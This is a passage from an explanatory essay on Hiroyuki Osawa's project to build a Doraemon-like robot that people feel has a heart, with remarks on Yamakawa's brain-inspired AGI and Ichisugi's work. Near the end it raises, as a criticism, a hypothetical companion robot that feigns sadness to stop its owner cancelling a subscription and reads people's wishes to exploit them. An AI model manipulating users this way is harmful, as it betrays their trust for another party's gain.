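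Its present case depends more on the argument about human values that Yamakawa made in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017). By 2024 he was writing that such systems have "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility". In April 2025 Yamakawa (2025), in *[CFP] Invitation to Submit* asked for papers on safe brain-inspired AI, including ways to work out what the parts of a trained network compute.

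The claim about interpretability has a reasonable basis. A BRA diagram gives every module a function and labels the data it sends, so an engineer knows where to look for the reward error, for example. Developers of a language model do not assign functions to its parts this way, so researchers have to discover them after training. But the labels in a BRA diagram record only what the designer intended, and each module may still contain a neural network that nobody understands. Yamakawa himself warns that learning modules often behave differently from their design. His tests of resemblance to the brain could catch some of these differences, if they work on large systems.

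The claim that a brain-like machine would be more compatible with humans is harder to defend. Yamakawa expects people to communicate more easily with a machine that thinks as they do, and suggests that knowledge of human cognitive disorders could help explain its faults. Both ideas are sensible, but a human-like architecture would not by itself give a machine good values. People share the same brain architecture but want very different things, and some of them are dangerous. A convincing test would compare a brain-like system with a language model of similar ability, but WBAI does not yet have a system capable enough.

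## What kind of AI does Osawa want to build, and what does he say about its place in society?

Osawa wants to build a robot that people accept as Doraemon and feel has a heart. In the manga, Doraemon lives with a boy called Nobita and brings out a gadget to help when Nobita comes to him crying about a problem. Osawa pointed out to tourism.jp that the results are often poor, but he is impressed that the story carries on anyway. His research is about the relationship between Doraemon and Nobita, and he says little about the gadgets.

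### What would count as Doraemon?

Osawa told *Ad Studies* in 2023 that an engineer can define something they plan to build either by the functions it must have or by social recognition, which means that it qualifies if people think it does. He chose social recognition for Doraemon. He had asked his Twitter followers whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft, and about 60 per cent said hard and 40 per cent soft. If he followed the majority, he would build a Doraemon that was wrong for the other 40 per cent.

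He thinks people already define friendship this way. Two people are friends because they think they are, and nobody checks whether a friend sends a message once a week and helps in a crisis.

Osawa's rule is that a robot is Doraemon if everyone accepts it as Doraemon. This suits a character whom people of different ages and cultures imagine differently, but it gives engineers no specification. They have to build something and ask people about it to find out whether they have succeeded. The poll also suggests that no single design would satisfy everyone. In practice, Osawa treats recognition as a matter of degree and aims for robots that people find more and more like Doraemon.

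Osawa made a thirty-year plan in 2014. The Japanese interview in *塾* describes 2044 as the year of *kanryō*, the end of the project, and not of *kansei*, a perfected Doraemon. The whole world would have to accept a perfected Doraemon, and he believes each person has their own image of it. He still intends to do everything he can to build one that everyone accepts. The distinction is honest, but it makes the deadline easy to meet, since the project can end on time whatever the robot is like.

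By 2023 Osawa had finished the first quarter of the plan. He listed a definition of Doraemon, a prototype robot and a doctorate on AGI among the results of the first ten years. By the end of the second quarter, in 2029, he wants to have results from what he calls a "community AI project" and more freedom to concentrate on Doraemon. He hopes that the experts and members of the public who help will find happiness in the work itself. He also runs a club where children try to build Doraemon.

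### A heart that people perceive

Osawa considers *kokoro*, a word for heart that also covers mind and feeling, the essence of Doraemon's intelligence. He points out that people are sure they have a heart in this sense, yet nobody has found an organ or brain region that contains it. He therefore applies the same definition as before, that something has a heart if everyone accepts that it does. This allowed him to stop looking for a "heart" program to install in a robot and to study what makes people see a heart in something.

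Osawa draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and explains them with a smartphone. If you let go of it, you expect it to fall, because you are thinking about gravity (the physical stance). If you swipe the screen, you expect the next page to appear, because you have learned how the phone is designed to work (the design stance). When a friend rings, you forget about the physics and the software and think about what your friend wants (the intentional stance). Osawa says that to feel a heart in something is to be able to predict and interpret it through the intentional stance.

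The phone call is an imperfect example, because the intentions belong to the friend and not to the phone. A robot has to get people to take this stance towards the robot itself. Osawa's plan has three steps:

1. Build a robot that makes people feel it has a heart.
2. Work out what information people use when they feel this, and write a program that does the same, so that the robot can perceive a heart in people.
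3. Let the robot apply that program to its own behaviour, so that it perceives a heart in itself.

For example, in the second step the robot might see Nobita slump at his desk and infer that he wants to avoid his homework. In the third step, it might notice that it has turned back from the front door three times and infer that it does not want to go out. It would then be describing itself in terms of wishes, although nobody had written a program called "heart".

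The first two steps are ordinary research problems, and until 2022 Osawa's laboratory had a team for each. The third is more speculative. A robot could describe its own wishes correctly and still feel nothing, and a definition based on social recognition does not distinguish it from a robot that does feel. Osawa calls the scheme provisional and hopes to find a better one. He also looks for ideas in his own life. When he is unhappy, he tries to work out what model of the mind would explain the feeling.

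### Why Nobita makes the robot easier to build

HAI treats the person and the robot as one system. Keio University quotes Osawa comparing this to Nobita and Doraemon, and he adds that human support lowers the technical hurdles. One of his examples is a robotic rubbish bin by another researcher, Michio Okada. It has no hands to pick up rubbish, so it wriggles about until children notice and put the rubbish in.

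A robot has less to do when a person helps it. For example, to return a comic book to a high shelf in Nobita's room alone, Doraemon must recognise the book, steer around the mess on the floor, grip the book without tearing it, and reach the shelf. With Nobita there, it needs only to find the book, look from the book to the shelf, and make a sound to show that it wants help. Nobita understands and puts the book away. The robot no longer needs an arm, and Nobita does most of the difficult planning.

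This works only if Nobita understands what the robot wants and cares enough to get up. The perceived heart is therefore useful because it persuades people to help. However, the robot can do nothing about the book while Nobita is at school.

### Minidora and the experiments

Osawa, Kawasaki and three colleagues made this dependence on people part of a proposal for AGI research in *汎用人工知能研究のマイルストーンとしての擬人化キャラクター* ("Anthropomorphic characters as a milestone for AGI research", 2017). They suggested building Minidora, a character from the *Doraemon* anime. Minidora cannot speak a natural language and needs human help, but they assumed that it understands the world much as people do. They argued that these limits made Minidora both more feasible and more valuable to society. They matched several of its abilities to existing research and proposed the character as a platform for work on HAI and pattern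 recognition.

A later study from the laboratory looked at how people understand a partner without full language. Its title, listed in the chemical company artience's 2024 joint research announcement, *Osawa Laboratory, Nihon University, College of Humanities and Sciences*, refers to the clues in *shiritori* and their effect on how people infer meaning in a "quasi" natural language. *Shiritori* is a game in which each word must begin with the last syllable of the one before. After *ringo* (apple), the next word must start with *go*, so a player who hears only an indistinct noise can still guess *gorira* (gorilla). The rules partly make up for the unclear speech, much as Nobita does with the book.

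In October 2024, Koki Kimura, Osawa and two colleagues presented another experiment, about what happens when a robot stops. Osawa (2025) summarised it in a research report for his university. A motionless robot can make a bad impression on people, and the team examined whether they could remove that impression by having the agent's "soul" leave the robot's body first, so that only an empty machine stops. The idea follows directly from Osawa's account of the heart, because a person who has been treating the robot as somebody needs a reason to stop doing so. For both this experiment and the Minidora prototype, it is unclear how many people took part or how much the design helped, so there is still little evidence that Osawa's methods make people feel a heart in a robot.

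### From avoiding language to using it

Minidora's lack of speech also reflected Osawa's view of language at the time. He told *塾* he had avoided language in the early stages because a Doraemon that used words superficially would make the essential part of intelligence harder to see. A robot without speech has to show any understanding through its actions, while one that says "I'm sorry you're sad" may seem to understand sadness when it has only produced a suitable sentence.

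Large language models changed his mind. He came to feel they had captured the essence of intelligence (or "something fundamental" about it, in Keio's more cautious English wording) and began to use them. He now wants a Doraemon that can connect with people through both *kokoro* and *kotoba* (language). He does not say when he changed his mind, but it had affected his work by March 2024, when he and six colleagues presented a way to combine conversational AI with a "model of others", a program's representation of what another person wants or believes.

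If Nobita says "It's hot in here", a chatbot might agree or offer advice about heat. A system that also models Nobita might infer from his glance at the window that he wants someone to open it. Osawa's 2025 report describes two methods of this general kind, LEC and CEL. CEL builds a model of others into a large language model. He reported that LEC performed better, and he won a government grant to continue the work.

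Osawa still thinks that conventional deep learning alone will struggle to produce a heart that everybody would recognise as Doraemon's. By his own definition, this depends on people's reactions, so settling it would mean asking many users whether they feel a heart in a chatbot and comparing their answers with those of people who had met one of his robots. He offers no such comparison. His argument for adding HAI is plausible, but the success of language models has already overturned one of his assumptions about how to reach Doraemon.

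### How this differs from whole brain architecture

Osawa continued to pursue AGI after he took up HAI. His 2020 doctoral thesis was on how people and agents adapt to each other "toward the realization of AGI", and he still studies the hippocampus. Like the founders of the WBA movement, he wants a human-like machine and expects to need neuroscience and cognitive science to build it.

Osawa differs from Ichisugi about where intelligence is. Ichisugi's goal is to understand how the brain processes information and to build a brain-like AGI, according to *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025). A researcher with that goal looks for intelligence inside the head.

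Osawa argues that intelligence exists only in combination with an environment. A naked person in outer space or the deep sea cannot survive and so stops being an intelligent system. A Japanese speaker who knows no English would still seem intelligent abroad but would struggle to communicate. A program would be the same in all these places, so he concludes that it cannot be the whole of intelligence. The language example is more useful for his purposes because it shows that a robot's ability to communicate depends partly on who is listening. Neither example shows that the inner mechanism is unimportant, since the traveller, unlike a stone, can learn English.

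A machine could also meet one aim and not the other. A system that copied the brain closely and could learn any task would satisfy the WBA approach even if nobody felt affection for it. Minidora would fail as an AGI because it cannot speak or manage alone, but Osawa could still consider it a success if people accepted it as a companion. That is why he and his colleagues called it a milestone for AGI research and not AGI itself.

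### Work, happiness and risk

Osawa is optimistic about AI's effect on society, and he talks mostly about how people will come to accept it. In 2023 he gave *Ad Studies* the example of grandparents who are baffled by a smartphone until a grandchild offers to practise with them. He wants technology itself to provide the reassurance a grandchild gives, so that everyone can feel it belongs to them, not only experts. In the artience announcement of July 2024, he said he wanted to make HAI an industry and believed this would make the world much happier. A researcher in his laboratory added that a world like Doraemon's would need a personal agent close to each person and a society that tolerates such agents.

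Osawa's fullest remarks on work come from a January 2025 interview with tourism.jp. He said that technology now moves too fast for even specialists to predict, and that ChatGPT was "both expected and unexpected" because he had expected something unpredictable to happen. He thinks people who accept new technology will do well, so they should keep some time free to try it. If a machine cuts an eight-hour job to seven hours, they could spend the spare hour travelling. This assumes that the worker gets to keep the hour. Osawa did not discuss the possibility that an employer might fill it with more work or employ fewer people.

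A search found no statement by Osawa on catastrophic risk, AI alignment, regulation or dependence on machines. His interviewers at Keio, *Ad Studies* and tourism.jp did not ask about these subjects, so his silence is not evidence that he dismisses them.

A more immediate concern with his research is that a robot designed to seem caring may win trust it does not deserve. Suppose a company sells a companion robot that droops sadly whenever its owner thinks of cancelling the subscription. The owner feels that it has a heart, so the first of Osawa's three steps has succeeded, but the robot is serving the company. The second step could make matters worse, because a program that can read people's wishes can also be used to exploit them. Tetsuya Matsui (2023), in *HAIにおける「他者モデル」の限界とアップデートへの見通し* ("The limits of the 'model of others' in HAI and prospects for updating it"), writes that the faults of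 research based on models of others include ethical problems and a poor fit with the inconsistency of real interactions.

Osawa does not seem to have answered this objection in public. Defining the heart by social recognition does not resolve it, because people can agree that a robot has a heart and still be wrong about what it will do. The grandchild with the smartphone has earned the grandparents' trust over many years, but a new robot has not. Minidora's inability to speak offered some protection, since few people would take financial advice from such a robot. A Doraemon that talks fluently would not, so Osawa's turn to language models makes the objection more pressing for his project than it was in 2017.
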